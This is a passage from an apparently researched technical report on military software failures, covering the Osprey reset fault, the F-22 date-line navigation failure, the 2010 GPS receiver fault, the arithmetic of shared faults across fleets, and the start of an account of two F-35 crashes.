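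Lieutenant Colonel Wainwright, who answered technical questions at Berndt's briefing, said that after this hydraulic failure the reset should have done "absolutely nothing" except turn off the light. Berndt called what happened an "anomaly". When a reporter asked him to be more specific, he said he did not know whether the problem was in the design, manufacture or installation.

Ladkin considered three possible meanings of the word. It might have meant a coding fault, where the code did not match its design. The code might have matched a design that was incompatible with the rest of the control system. Or the requirements might have allowed the pitch changes, without anyone having worked out what one reset, or several in quick succession, would do to the aircraft.

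Wainwright's remark at first persuaded Ladkin that either the code or the software design was wrong. He began to doubt this when he read the panel's recommendations, which emphasised testing the whole control system with pilots at the controls. If the code had simply departed from its design, he reasoned, the panel should have recommended checking the code against the design.

This is weak evidence. The panel also recommended an independent audit of how the flight control software had been developed, which would presumably require comparing the code with the design. The panel's wording is better evidence that the fault was in the design. It blamed "an inappropriate flight control software design feature", though it also used the broader term "software defect".

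By the panel's standard, the software was wrong in either case. The Osprey's designers aimed for an aircraft that would fly normally after one failure and could still land safely after a second. The panel therefore concluded that the software should never make the aircraft unsafe after a single electrical, mechanical or hydraulic failure. The burst hydraulic line was a single failure, and the software's response to the reset made it fatal.

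In a newsgroup post, *V-22 Osprey and exception handling*, Ken Garlington (2001) suggested how a reset could move the rotors. A flight control program continually compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and corrects the difference. If the program restarts in mid-flight, it may lose track of the corrections it was making, so its next command can be a sudden jump. Garlington wrote that he knew of other aircraft in which a reset could cause a small bump. He was openly speculating, and neither the Marine Corps nor the panel published an explanation this detailed. He also compared the crash with the loss of the Ariane 5, whose software responded to an error by shutting down. He thought that in both cases the response did not suit the failure.

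### A fault in the recovery procedure

The reset was part of a recovery procedure, which a crew uses only after something else has failed. A fault in recovery code therefore has far fewer chances to appear than a fault in the code for ordinary flight, which runs whenever the aircraft is in the air. This fault could appear only if a particular stretch of hydraulic line leaked and the crew had time to press the reset button. The panel found that it had gone unnoticed in laboratory tests and in flying aircraft for more than four years.

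A similar failure nearly exposed the software fault in February 2000, when another Osprey lost part of its hydraulic power, this time on the right side. It happened shortly after take-off, and the pilot landed back on the long runway he had just left. He did not have time for the reset procedure in the manual, so he never triggered the software fault. Maintainers replaced the hydraulic line and returned the aircraft to service. The successful landing would have made the hydraulic failure look manageable, and it did not reveal the problem with the reset button.

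Berndt said the December crew had "reacted immediately and correctly" and considered them blameless. Jontz (2001), in *Marines*, reports two gaps in their records. Sweaney's qualification for night flying had technically expired, and no record showed that either pilot had completed the required monthly exams on emergency procedures. Berndt said neither gap contributed to the crash. This is convincing, because a crew that knew the procedure perfectly would have pressed the same button, perhaps sooner.

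The repeated presses are harder to assess. Ramon Lopez, who reported on the findings for *Flight International*, wrote that the crew pressed the button up to ten times "as trained". Berndt's remarks establish that the procedure was to press it, but not that the manual called for pressing it repeatedly. Ladkin points out that the repetition came either from the manual or from the pilots' own choice. Both are usually classed as human factors, so he thinks Berndt was wrong to rule out human factors as a cause of the accident.

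Ladkin was tracing causes, not assigning blame, and his point is compatible with clearing the crew. The pilots were trying to regain control, and the less stable the aircraft became, the more reason they had to press the button again. They had at most 30 seconds, at night and at low altitude, to work out that pressing it was causing the problem, and an emergency procedure is supposed to spare pilots that kind of diagnosis.

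### What people knew before the crash

The Marine Corps knew much more about the hydraulic problem than about the software. Investigators found reports dating to June 1999 of wire bundles rubbing against hydraulic lines. Berndt said Bell Boeing, the manufacturers' joint venture, had issued a service bulletin about the chafing roughly a year before his briefing. After the crash, inspectors found chafing on all eight remaining Ospreys, according to CBS News' *Marines Knew Of Osprey Flaw*.

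On the aircraft that crashed, a bundle of wires had worn partway through a titanium tube, which then burst under pressure. Berndt said that maintenance crews had carried out every required inspection. They could hardly have found this damage, because the nacelle had few openings for inspection and the panel concluded that nobody could inspect that tube. The squadron's commander had admitted to falsifying maintenance records, but Marine Corps officials said that this had nothing to do with the crash, and accurate records would not have made the tube visible.

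Nobody seems to have had a similar warning about the software. Berndt said nothing before December had indicated that it would malfunction, and he did not know why testing had missed the fault.

Several of the squadron's pilots said that more rigorous testing could have detected the software fault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cover-Up Contributed to Osprey Crash, Panel Says*. The pilots had served on the mishap board, a separate safety investigation with 12 members. They also believed that the hydraulic and software problems had slipped through because the Marine Corps wanted approval for full production, which would have freed up money to redesign both systems. A Marine Corps spokesman declined to comment on the allegations while the accident report was pending.

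These pilots spoke anonymously, but their technical judgement deserves some weight because they had taken part in an official investigation, and the panel's findings on testing support it. Their claim about motive is weaker, especially where it concerns the software. They said they were certain that paperwork about the hydraulic flaw had gone up the chain of command, but the newspaper reported no comparable warning about the reset. CBS News adds that GAO had found the Marine Corps skipped some Osprey tests to save money and meet deadlines, but it does not connect those tests with the flight control software.

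### The panel's findings and the work that followed

Boeing was responsible for developing and testing the flight control system. It had a test rig in Philadelphia that could run the software with real hydraulics and simulated flight loads. The panel found that, before the crash, Boeing had not tested the software with the hydraulics in the condition that occurred over North Carolina. The rig also had limited ability to include a pilot in tests. When engineers checked the software in 1996, they assessed a set of abnormal conditions and failures only by analysis.

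The missing test was therefore fairly specific. Testers would have had to disable the shared line, a technique known as fault injection, and have a pilot carry out the emergency procedure. The accident resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents in that two failures interacted unexpectedly, but crews following the manual would press the button after this kind of hydraulic failure.

The aircraft's safety calculations were also weaker than they looked. The Naval Air Systems Command, which oversaw the programme, required that the flight control system have no more than one catastrophic failure in 10 million flight hours. To show that it met this requirement, the contractors analysed the system's layout and the predicted reliability of its parts. This is normal in the industry, and flight testing could not have confirmed the figure, since the Osprey flew only 3,883 test hours between 1989 and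 2000. But the hydraulic parts were failing more often than predicted. Calculations based on how often parts fail are also poorly suited to software, which does not wear out.

Navy policy required special care, such as extra quality inspections, for any part whose failure alone could destroy the aircraft. The shared line received too little attention because it did not qualify, since an Osprey could still fly after losing it. The panel recommended controls for every exception to the aircraft's redundancy rules, including those where a failure would leave the aircraft able to fly.

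The panel wanted a full risk assessment of the software, in addition to the independent audit, before the Osprey flew again. It also said flights should not resume until reviewers had judged whether the emergency procedures and software test cases were adequate and engineers had run both in the integrated test facilities.

Some of this work had begun by the time the panel reported. Boeing had upgraded its simulation facilities and was running the failure scenarios it had previously only analysed. It was also testing every flight control emergency procedure with a pilot at the controls. It had brought in experienced outside engineers to help review the system's requirements and design. Route Fifty's *At JAG's behest, Navy reviews Osprey's software* (2001) reported in May that the Navy was reviewing the software, as the Marine Corps investigators had recommended.

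These accounts describe reviews and tests in progress, and none explains how engineers corrected the reset. The Ospreys were still grounded when General John Dailey, the panel's chairman, testified to Congress on 1 May. He recommended continuing the programme but said, in the House Armed Services Committee's *V–22 Osprey Program* (2001), that the aircraft was not mature enough for full-rate production or operational use.

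## The F-22s at the International Date Line, 2007

On 10 February 2007, several US Air Force F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems over the Pacific while flying from Hawaii to the Japanese island of Okinawa. The pilots tried and failed to restart the systems in flight, then followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, where everyone landed safely. Engineers corrected the software within days, and ten F-22s reached Kadena Air Base on Okinawa on 17 and 18 February, according to the Air Force press release *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007).

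The F-22 Raptor was the Air Force's newest fighter, and this was its first overseas deployment. The jets, from the 27th Fighter Squadron at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, had stopped at Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii. The trouble began as they crossed the International Date Line, where the calendar changes by a day. In that part of the Pacific, the line follows the 180° meridian, where longitude changes from west to east.

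The evidence for this incident is weaker than for the Patriot or the Osprey. No investigation is public, so this account relies on brief Air Force statements and on less reliable sources, mainly a retired general's television interview and an unverified memo.

### What the Air Force confirmed

The Air Force at first confirmed little. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) reported the Air Force's statement that the jets had returned because of a navigation software issue, which Lieutenant General Chip Utterback called "minor". When the aviation news service FlightGlobal asked about rumours that the date line was involved, the Air Force declined to discuss specific systems or locations, citing operational security.

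The Air Force released more details about two weeks later. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports an Air Force colonel's account of a "navigation anomaly" that affected several computer systems on six jets. During the flight, one pilot contacted Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, and several pilots tried restarts without success. Air Force officials told Time that the trouble began about a third of the way through the 12-hour flight and affected GPS and communications links.

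In an Orlando Sentinel article by Burnett and Cobbs (2007), reprinted in *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More*, Lockheed officials called it a coincidence that the problem occurred at the date line. This is hard to believe. On the direct route, the 180° meridian is a little under a third of the way from Hawaii to Okinawa, which matches what the officials told Time. A fault that depended on running time, like the Patriot's, could also hit several aircraft that had started up together, but it would probably have appeared when these jets flew from Virginia to Hawaii just before, since the Pacific part of that journey alone takes more than four hours.

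### The claim that "all systems dumped"

Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force major general, gave the most dramatic account of the flight on CNN on 24 February. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* (2007) reproduces much of the interview. Shepperd said that "all systems dumped" at the date line and blamed an error in a couple of lines of code, but he did not say how he knew this.

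His words can't be literally true. As he explained in the same interview, computers link the F-22 pilot's stick to the control surfaces, with no direct mechanical connection, so the jets could not have flown back to Hawaii if every computer had failed. When he listed the systems he meant, he named navigation, the fuel systems and only part of the communications.

Later authors repeated the stronger claim. Paul Scharre's think-tank report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) describes a "total computer failure" on eight jets and cites only Shepperd's interview. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2007) instead claims that restarts worked for some pilots, but it gives no source, and the Air Force's account contradicts this.

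### The unverified memo

A purported Air Force memo dated 12 February gives far more detail. DingerX (2007) posted a copy on the technology site Slashdot in *F-22 Navigation Glitch*. Part of the same text appears in *Why we have backups* (2007), a post on a light-aircraft forum, but a second copy doesn't corroborate the first.

According to the memo, six jets crossed the line about four hours after take-off, and both navigation units failed on all six. These units, called GINS, combine GPS with inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own movements. The pilots lost their heading, their navigation aids and all indication of attitude (the aircraft's angle relative to the horizon). They still had airspeed, altitude and a backup radio. The flight controls, radar and fuel system had faults of some kind, but the engines, electrical system and air refuelling worked normally.

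The list of losses makes technical sense. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman builds navigation systems for F/A-22 Raptor* (2005) describes the GINS as the source of the aircraft's attitude, heading, velocity and position. The memo is also consistent with the Air Force's later statements about the failed restarts and the call to Lockheed. It is probably genuine, or at least written by someone who knew the aircraft well, but its details are unconfirmed.

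If the memo is genuine, it explains much of the disagreement about how many jets were involved. It describes a first group of six and a second group of two, about an hour behind, that turned back before reaching the line, for a total of eight. In slatr's longer forum copy of the CNN interview, the presenter mentions both six and eight. Twelve was the size of the whole deployment. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* cites an Air Force spokesman as saying that a dozen were on their way and six malfunctioned. Six is therefore the best-supported figure for the aircraft that failed, though the number in the air is less clear. The memo does not explain why Aviation Week's *F-22 problems prompt Pentagon review* refers to four lead aircraft crossing the line.

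The jets left Hawaii on Saturday 10 February, but Kadena's press release gives the date as 11 February. Both dates can be correct, because Japan is 19 hours ahead and it was already Sunday there for most of that Saturday in Hawaii.

The memo may explain Lockheed's denial. It describes the failure as "coincidental with" crossing the date line, meaning that the two happened at the same time. If company officials used the word that way, reporters could easily have thought they meant the timing was chance. This is a guess, and Lockheed may simply have been denying responsibility.

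### How a change of longitude could cause the failure

The fault was more likely in the handling of longitude than of the date. The memo places it in the GINS software, at the change between east and west longitude. *Blame Navigation Software*, a comment in Aviation Week, suggests a fault in calculating latitude or longitude, and points out that using Coordinated Universal Time, which is the same everywhere, is standard practice. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* also favours longitude, but gives no source. *Time* blamed the change of date because GPS receivers need precise times and dates, but GPS satellites broadcast a continuous time that does not jump at the date line. The faulty code is not public, so the following example is only an illustration.

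Programs often store longitude as a number between −180° and +180°, with west as negative. A jet flying west towards the date line sees its longitude fall to −179.99°. A moment later it is on the other side, at +179.99°. It has moved 0.02° west, but subtracting the old longitude from the new one gives

179.99° − (−179.99°) = 359.98°.

At 25° north, one degree of longitude is about 101 kilometres, so the jet has really moved about two kilometres, which takes eight seconds at 250 metres per second. The program would calculate that the jet had travelled more than 36,000 kilometres in that time, at about 4,500 kilometres per second, and in the wrong direction. A program that averaged two position readings from either side of the line would also place the jet over the Sahara, because the average of the two longitudes is 0°.

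An inertial unit would be particularly vulnerable to an error like this. It works out its position by adding up small movements, and the result slowly drifts, so the software compares it with the GPS position and corrects the difference. If one estimate is ten metres west of the line and the other is ten metres east of it, plain subtraction gives a difference of nearly 360° of longitude. The software might then apply an enormous correction, or detect the implausible difference and shut the unit down, and a spare running the same program would fail too. The unit also uses its speed and position to track which way is down as the aircraft moves around the curved Earth, so the attitude display could fail along with the map.

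The usual remedy is to bring the difference back into the range from −180° to +180°. If λ₁ is the old longitude and λ₂ the new one, the program calculates

((λ₂ − λ₁ + 180) mod 360) − 180,

where "mod 360" means the remainder after dividing by 360. For the jet above, this gives −0.02°, as it should. But some programming languages, including C, give a negative remainder when the number divided is negative. In those languages the formula works for a jet flying west across the line and fails for one flying east, when it gives −359.98° instead of 0.02°. A tester should therefore try the crossing in both directions.

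| Simulated flight | Old longitude | New longitude | Plain subtraction | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West over Nevada | −115.00° | −115.02° | −0.02° | −0.02° |
| West across Greenwich | 0.01° | −0.01° | −0.02° | −0.02° |
| West across the date line | −179.99° | 179.99° | 359.98° | −0.02° |
| East across the date line | 179.99° | −179.99° | −359.98° | 0.02° |

Plain subtraction gives the right answer everywhere except at the date line, so thousands of hours of flying elsewhere would not have revealed the fault. A simulated flight of a few seconds across the line would reveal it, because the calculated speed would change when it should stay at 250 metres per second. This check is an example of boundary testing, trying inputs on either side of a point where the rules change.

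The illustration does not fully explain why the restarts failed. According to the memo, the pilots tried resetting the date and time and restarting the avionics, then tried again after crossing back to the Hawaiian side. The fault cleared only after they had landed and shut the aircraft down completely. A bad value might have survived the restarts in flight, or the inertial sensors might have needed the aircraft to be stationary to determine its attitude again. Either way, restarting, which would have worked at Dhahran, could not help these pilots until they were on the ground.

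### Why nobody had found it

The date line's location was well known, and the Air Force had planned the route across it. Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester from 2001 to 2005, told Government Executive (*Raptor's Roost*, 2007) that it was "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything" in software as complex as the F-22's. He recalled that extensive testing in the late 1990s found so many avionics problems that it slowed the programme.

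Christie is right about the software as a whole, which had 1.7 million lines of code according to Time. But this is a weak excuse for missing the date line, since the rules for longitude change in very few places and a tester could quickly list them all. The F-22's earlier flying also gave little reassurance about this risk. The test bases he mentioned are in California and Nevada, and the squadron's previous deployment was to Alaska, so all of that flying was in western longitudes.

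The memo suggests a more specific reason. It describes earlier laboratory tests of flights over the date line and the poles, which found no problems. Most of these tests fed simulated GINS readings to the rest of the avionics instead of using a real GINS. If those readings changed correctly at the line, the tests would have shown that the other systems could handle the crossing, but they would not have run the faulty program. Engineers reproduced the failure only when they used the actual GINS hardware and software, on the weekend of the flight.

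The Raptor Avionics Integration Laboratory, one of the two laboratories the memo names, certainly existed. Lockheed Martin (2002) announced that the laboratory would combine the aircraft's hardware with its latest software and test them under simulated operational conditions. Simulating some components is reasonable, because a real inertial unit on a laboratory bench does not move and so will not produce the readings of a flight across the Pacific. But then somebody has to test how the real unit behaves at the date line, and the memo does not mention whether Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, had done so.

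### The tankers and the weather

The tankers were there to supply fuel, but they also became the fallback for navigation. Their crews could find Hawaii, and the fighter pilots could follow them by sight. According to the memo, the flight leader also reached Lockheed's engineers through a tanker. Each F-22 had a second GINS, but it evidently shared the first one's fault. The KC-135 tanker did not, because it is a much older design with its own navigation equipment.

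Good weather mattered because the pilots had no attitude display. If cloud had hidden the horizon, they couldn't have reliably told whether their aircraft were banking. Shepperd thought the jets could probably have found Hawaii even without the tankers, but that bad weather on the approach could have caused real trouble. Christie said that losing navigation and communications in bad weather or during a military operation could have been disastrous.

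Utterback described the issue as "minor," and the software may have needed only a small change, but the fighters' safe return depended on help that they would not always have had. F-22s in combat could be far from their tankers, and nobody had designed the tankers as a backup for a navigation failure. Still, the six jets had working engines, could refuel, and had company and good enough weather to get home, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the Air Force nearly lost them all.

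### The correction

Engineers found the problem within hours, according to the Air Force. The correction took 48 hours, according to both Time and Shepperd, and the Air Force then applied it to its whole fleet of about 87 F-22s. The squadron's jets made test flights before setting off again, according to Computerwoche.

A senior Air Force officer told reporters that there were no plans for further testing of the F-22. On the same call, Colonel Tom Bergeson of the 1st Fighter Wing said that "there is no substitute for flying something" (Midnight Mike, 2007, a forum copy of a news report). Flying does expose problems that laboratories miss, as it did here, but this fault appeared in six aircraft at once, far out over the ocean. A ground test with the real navigation unit could have found it.

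The decision not to test further is easier to defend if the fault was an isolated mistake. If the memo is right, the laboratories' testing had a general weakness, because simulated navigation readings could miss other faults in the same unit. The Air Force may have fixed that weakness without announcing it, and the officer may only have meant that it planned no new flight-test campaign. Andrew Kornecki, an aviation software specialist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Orlando Sentinel that Lockheed should share the cause so that other engineers could benefit, but he doubted that commercial and security concerns would allow it.

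The correction seems to have worked. The squadron flew more than 685 sorties during the deployment, according to *Raptors return from historic deployment* (DeMayo, 2007), and the first jets were back in Virginia on 11 May. To get there, they had presumably crossed the date line again, this time flying east.

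## The military GPS receivers of 2010 and how one fault reaches a whole fleet

On 11 January 2010, the US Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control the GPS satellites. Some military users then reported that their receivers had lost the signal. Nobody had changed the receivers, but they contained a latent fault, which the new ground software triggered in thousands of them at about the same time. The trigger came from the satellites, so it reached the receivers wherever they were, whereas the F-22s' software failed only when the aircraft reached the date line.

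The evidence is mainly Air Force statements to reporters and a contract notice that the Air Force posted online on 30 April 2010 and later removed.

### What the Air Force disclosed

CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*, an Associated Press report from June 2010, has the fullest figures. Officials said the change could have affected 8,000 to 10,000 of the more than 800,000 receivers in military use. All the potentially affected receivers came from a division of Trimble Navigation of Sunnyvale, California. Civilian receivers use different signals and had no problems.

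SpaceNews, which saw the contract notice, reported in May that the fault was in two receiver models and that at least 86 American weapon systems used receivers of the affected type. The notice named only two of these systems, one of them Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell. According to the notice, the Army suspended its use because a shell given wrong information by its receiver "could fall on friendly troops or civilians".

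The Air Force gave reporters a milder account. It told the Associated Press that the problem had not grounded any weapon already in use, and HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January* cites the Air Force's statement that only one programme had halted operations, as a precaution. Perhaps officials did not count a suspended shell as a grounded weapon. The notice's writers had to justify giving Trimble a $900,000 contract without competition, so they had a reason to stress the danger, while press officers had a reason to play it down. Still, the detail about Excalibur is specific, and officials are unlikely to have invented it.

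The other named system was the X-47B, an uncrewed jet the Navy was developing to fly from aircraft carriers. The notice put the cost of grounding it at almost $1 million a day. Captain Jeffrey Penfield, the programme manager, told SpaceNews that a solution had arrived within a month and worked in tests. A Navy spokeswoman said the problem had not delayed the programme.

The Air Force said that within two weeks the military had found the cause and started to develop and install a temporary fix. It did not disclose when all the receivers that needed the temporary fix had it. By early May, Trimble had finished a permanent fix for one model and was close to finishing one for the other, but both fixes still had to pass a security review. The Air Force was distributing the permanent fix by June, almost five months after the failure, and gave no completion date.

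### How unchanged receivers stopped working

GPS consists of satellites, the ground stations that control them, and the users' receivers. The affected receivers contained a security component called the Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module, or SAASM. Spoofing means transmitting a false GPS signal to mislead a receiver. For the protection to work fully, the ground stations needed matching software. GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2010) shows that troops received the first equipment with SAASM in 2004, but that the ground software, due in September 2005, arrived 52 months late, in January 2010.

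The receivers therefore contained software for handling a message that nobody had yet sent. GPS World's *New Kid on the Block* explains that the update introduced a code that let receivers check that a message came from GPS. Most manufacturers' receivers handled it correctly, but one manufacturer's could not complete the check. Such checks are meant to reject signals that might be false, which is presumably why these receivers lost a genuine one.

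The fault in the Osprey's reset procedure had few chances to appear because crews rarely needed the procedure. The GPS fault could not appear before January 2010, however long the receivers ran, because until then they had processed only the old message. Their years of trouble-free service were therefore no evidence that they would work with the new one.

The Air Force and Trimble disagreed about who was responsible. General Robert Kehler, who led Air Force Space Command, said in February, "This is a receiver problem," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In e-mails to the Associated Press, the Air Force first blamed defective software in the receivers and later called the problem a compatibility issue rather than a defect. Trimble said it had tested the receivers to Air Force specifications before the change and found no problems.

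In September the GPS Wing, the Air Force unit in charge of developing the system, agreed with Kehler. Its briefing to civilian users, *GPSW Panel Session* (2010), traced the failure to receivers that did not comply with the interface documents, which set out the signals a receiver must handle. It described the fault as "incorrect implementation/interpretation" of the SAASM function. An incorrect implementation is a coding fault, while an incorrect interpretation means that the engineers misread the document or that it was unclear.

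A misreading would also explain how Trimble's tests could have found nothing. The receivers would pass if the company had based its tests on the same misreading of the document. This is an inference, since neither side published the tests or the faulty code.

A reader of GPS World objected to headlines blaming the update, arguing that it had only revealed receivers that were already faulty. The editor agreed and apologised. Under this report's definitions, the reader was right that the fault was in the receivers, and the update was the trigger condition. But someone still needed to test the two together beforehand to prevent soldiers from losing their signal.

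The Air Force could have gone back to the old ground software, which would probably have restored the receivers without any repairs to them. GPS World reports that the Air Force kept the update because it needed it, and another one after it, to manage a new generation of satellites. The first of those satellites was due for launch that spring and was already years late. About 99% of military receivers were unaffected, so keeping the update was reasonable, but someone had to find and repair the rest.

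### What the tests had covered

The Air Force had tested some types of receiver with the new software, but not this one. A spokesman explained that the testers had no samples of it (Associated Press, 2010). James Hasik, a defence industry consultant, told the news agency that this was not shocking, because the market for GPS equipment had grown so large that "It's hard to track everything."

The way the Pentagon bought GPS equipment made it harder to track. The Air Force was responsible for the satellites and ground stations, while each service bought receivers for its own weapons. In 2009, GAO had recommended giving one official authority over all three parts of GPS. GAO's main concern was that new equipment arrived at different times, but this division of responsibility also helps explain how the testers could lack a receiver that at least 86 weapon systems used.

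The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had also urged the programme to test both new and older receivers as soon as possible. *NAVSTAR GPS*, DOT&E's review of the 2010 fiscal year, listed this among earlier recommendations that the Air Force had not satisfactorily addressed.

DOT&E said the Air Force discovered the receiver problems during testing. If so, the test included receivers that troops were relying on. The Air Force did not carry out operational testing of this generation of ground software until August, seven months after the January installation, according to the U.S. Air Force's *50th Space Wing officials accept ground system upgrades*.

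The GPS Wing then set out to obtain many receivers and test cases to try before any future change. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010) reported that when the Air Force prepared another ground upgrade that November, it checked that the new software produced exactly the same navigation message as the old. This is a strong regression test, because receivers that get an identical message have nothing new to react to. It could not have helped in January, because that update was meant to send something new.

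### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose a force has 100 identical units, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given mission. The expected number of failures is one per mission, whether the units fail independently or because of one shared fault.

If each of 100 units has a 1% chance of failing on a mission and the failures are independent, the chance that no unit fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which is effectively zero. If the units instead share one fault and always meet its trigger condition together, there is a 99% chance that none of them fails and a 1% chance that they all do.

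| Outcome of one mission | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No unit fails | 36.6% | 99% |
| Exactly one fails | 37.0% | 0% |
| Two to nine fail | 26.4% | 0% |
| Ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| All 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |

A commander who could manage without nine of the units would run short about once in 13 million missions if the faults were independent, and once in 100 if they were shared. Spare units would reduce the risk only if the faults were independent.

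Real fleets usually fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk accounts for nearly all of the chance of losing every unit at once. Suppose a tenth of each unit's 1% risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is independent. The chance of losing all 100 units at once is then 0.1%, or one mission in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10^200 if all of the risk were independent.

A shared fault also makes a good record less informative. If the 100 units have independent faults and each completes 50 missions, there are 5,000 separate trials, and a record with no failures would be almost impossible if the true failure rate were 1%. If the units share one fault, there are only 50 trials, and the chance of no failures is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Enlarging the fleet adds hours of experience but hardly any new evidence about the shared fault.

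Units with the same fault fail simultaneously only if they meet the trigger condition at the same time. Patriot batteries had the same clock fault but had been running for different lengths of time, so the Israeli recordings could serve as a warning before the attack on Dhahran. When the trigger is a broadcast signal, as in 2010, or a date, as with the Zune players, the first failure gives almost no warning because the others happen at the same time.

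In the GPS case, the share of military receivers at risk was also about 1%. Kehler said the problem affected only "handfuls", which was a fair description of that share. But the failures were concentrated in two models, so every copy of a weapon designed around one of them could lose GPS. If 1% of receivers had failed at random, most units would have had plenty of working ones nearby.

The other 99% kept working partly because the armed forces bought receivers from several manufacturers, whose engineers had not all made the same mistake. This variety limited the damage, but it also meant testers had more types to obtain and try. A single standard receiver would have been easier to test, but a fault the test missed could have affected the whole fleet.

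### Aggregate damage potential

A receiver that loses its signal mostly deprives people of something they need, but a weapon that selects its own targets can do harm by continuing to operate. Paul Scharre, in his CNAS report on autonomous weapons, defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a human operator can correct it. Damage potential depends on how destructive the weapon is, how much ammunition it carries, how fast and how far it can attack, and how long people take to intervene.

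Scharre then asks militaries to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of all the weapons of one type operating at the same time, since a software flaw in one is likely to be in the others. If there are N weapons and each could do harm D before anyone stops it, the total harm is at most N × D. One of his examples is the Harpy, a munition that can circle over an area for more than two and a half hours searching for radars, and dives into one when it finds it. A faulty Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, but 100 with the same fault could hit 100, and operators might not be able to recall those already in the air. A drone with several missiles could do more harm than a single Harpy, and might stay up for 8 to 24 hours.

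Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. But he worries that thousands of copies of a program might all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of people are extremely unlikely to do. He is broadly right but somewhat overstates how varied people are, because soldiers share training, manuals and displays. Any Osprey crew following the emergency procedure would have pressed the same reset button. However, people can notice that something is going wrong and stop, and some will do so sooner than others.

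It is also debatable how much weight the worst case deserves when the average is the same. A shared fault is no worse in the long run if 100 failures at once are 100 times as bad as one, but in war they are often worse than that. An army can absorb the loss of one air-defence battery much more easily than the loss of all of them on the same night, and a rival government might accept one stray attack as an accident but not 100. The average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of risk for weapons in these roles.

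The GPS failure supports only part of Scharre's argument. It shows that a single fault can disable thousands of units across many weapon systems, but there is no report that any weapon hit the wrong target as a result. The danger the Air Force described with Excalibur was closer to his concern, but the Army could stop firing the shells.

### One correction for every copy

Identical copies also have an advantage, because engineers need to find and correct a shared fault only once. The Air Force applied one correction to its whole F-22 fleet, and Trimble needed just two, one for each model, to repair as many as 10,000 receivers. Human error is harder to remove, because no single change can reliably correct how thousands of people act.

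The advantage depends on being able to reach every copy. The Air Force knew where its F-22s were, but the GPS Wing had to set up a crisis team to contact military users around the world and ask whether they had the affected receivers. According to the contract notice, some could not tell because the receiver was a card inside other equipment or was in an inaccessible place. Part of Trimble's $900,000 contract was for help finding the receivers.

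Distributing corrections quickly is also risky, because a faulty correction would reach every copy as quickly as a good one. Sending an update to a few units first limits that risk, but leaves the rest of the fleet with the old fault for longer.

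## Two F-35 crashes in which the software acted on false sensor readings, 2022 and 2025

An aircraft usually carries several sensors of each kind, and these identical parts can also fail together. The US Air Force lost two F-35A fighters this way. In each case, a single cause made several sensors give false readings at once. The first jet crashed at Hill Air Force Base, Utah, on 19 October 2022, after its software miscalculated the angle at which the jet met the air. The second crashed at Eielson Air Force Base, Alaska, on 28 January 2025, after its software switched in flight to the rules for a jet on the ground. Both pilots ejected with minor injuries. The Air Force valued the losses at $166.3 million and $196.5 million.

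An Air Force investigation board reported publicly on each crash, so the order of events is well established. The software itself is not public.

### How the F-35 uses air data

An F-35 pilot moves the stick to ask for a response, such as a roll to the left, and the flight control law works out how far each control surface must move to produce it. The answer depends heavily on speed, because the force on a control surface is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure of the air,

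q = ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the airspeed. At twice the speed, the same movement of a surface produces about four times the force, so the software needs to move the surface only about a quarter as far.

The software also needs the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the sideslip angle, which is how far the nose points left or right of the direction of travel. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) on the Hill crash, the F-35 calculates its speed, altitude and these angles with a program called the air data application. The program combines readings from motion sensors with air pressure readings from a probe and a port set flush with the skin on each side of the aircraft.

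The control law then feeds the results into a mathematical model of the aircraft, which predicts how the jet will respond to each movement of its control surfaces. If the air data are badly wrong, the model predicts how the jet would respond in a different flight condition, and the control law moves the surfaces to suit that condition.

### Ten seconds at Hill

The jet was the third of four returning from a training flight. As it lined up with the runway, it flew into the wake of the aircraft ahead, two spinning columns of air left by the wings. Most of the F-35 pilots the board interviewed had encountered such wakes regularly, and this pilot felt only a slight rumble. The timing of events is known from the flight recorder, which survived the crash.

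| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:08:27 | The jet enters the wake |
| 6:08:29 | A warning tells the pilot that some air data are degraded |
| 6:08:30 | The jet leaves the wake, and the pilot selects full power to abort the landing |
| 6:08:33 | The jet banks sharply to the left |
| 6:08:34 | The jet goes out of control |
| 6:08:35 | The pilot pushes the stick fully against the roll |
| 6:08:36 | The pilot ejects, about 200 feet above the ground |

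The sequence took about ten seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Crashed Due to Computer Glitch Caused by Turbulence*. The pilot ejected seven seconds after the first warning, which did not indicate that the jet was about to stop responding properly. When the jet went out of control, it had been in smooth air for about four seconds.

An F-35 test pilot who happened to be watching from the ground told the board that the jet looked normal until its control surfaces began making very large movements, probably as fast as they could go. He estimated that it was then flying 30 to 40 degrees sideways, whereas the control law normally limits commanded sideslip to 8 degrees during an approach. He thought the pilot had virtually no chance of recovering.

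### How the smoothing corrections added up

According to the board, the software rejected the bad readings, and the dangerous error arose from the way it switched between sources. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, summarised the cause as erratic inputs to the air data application that led to erroneous outputs, which makes it sound as though the software accepted the bad readings.

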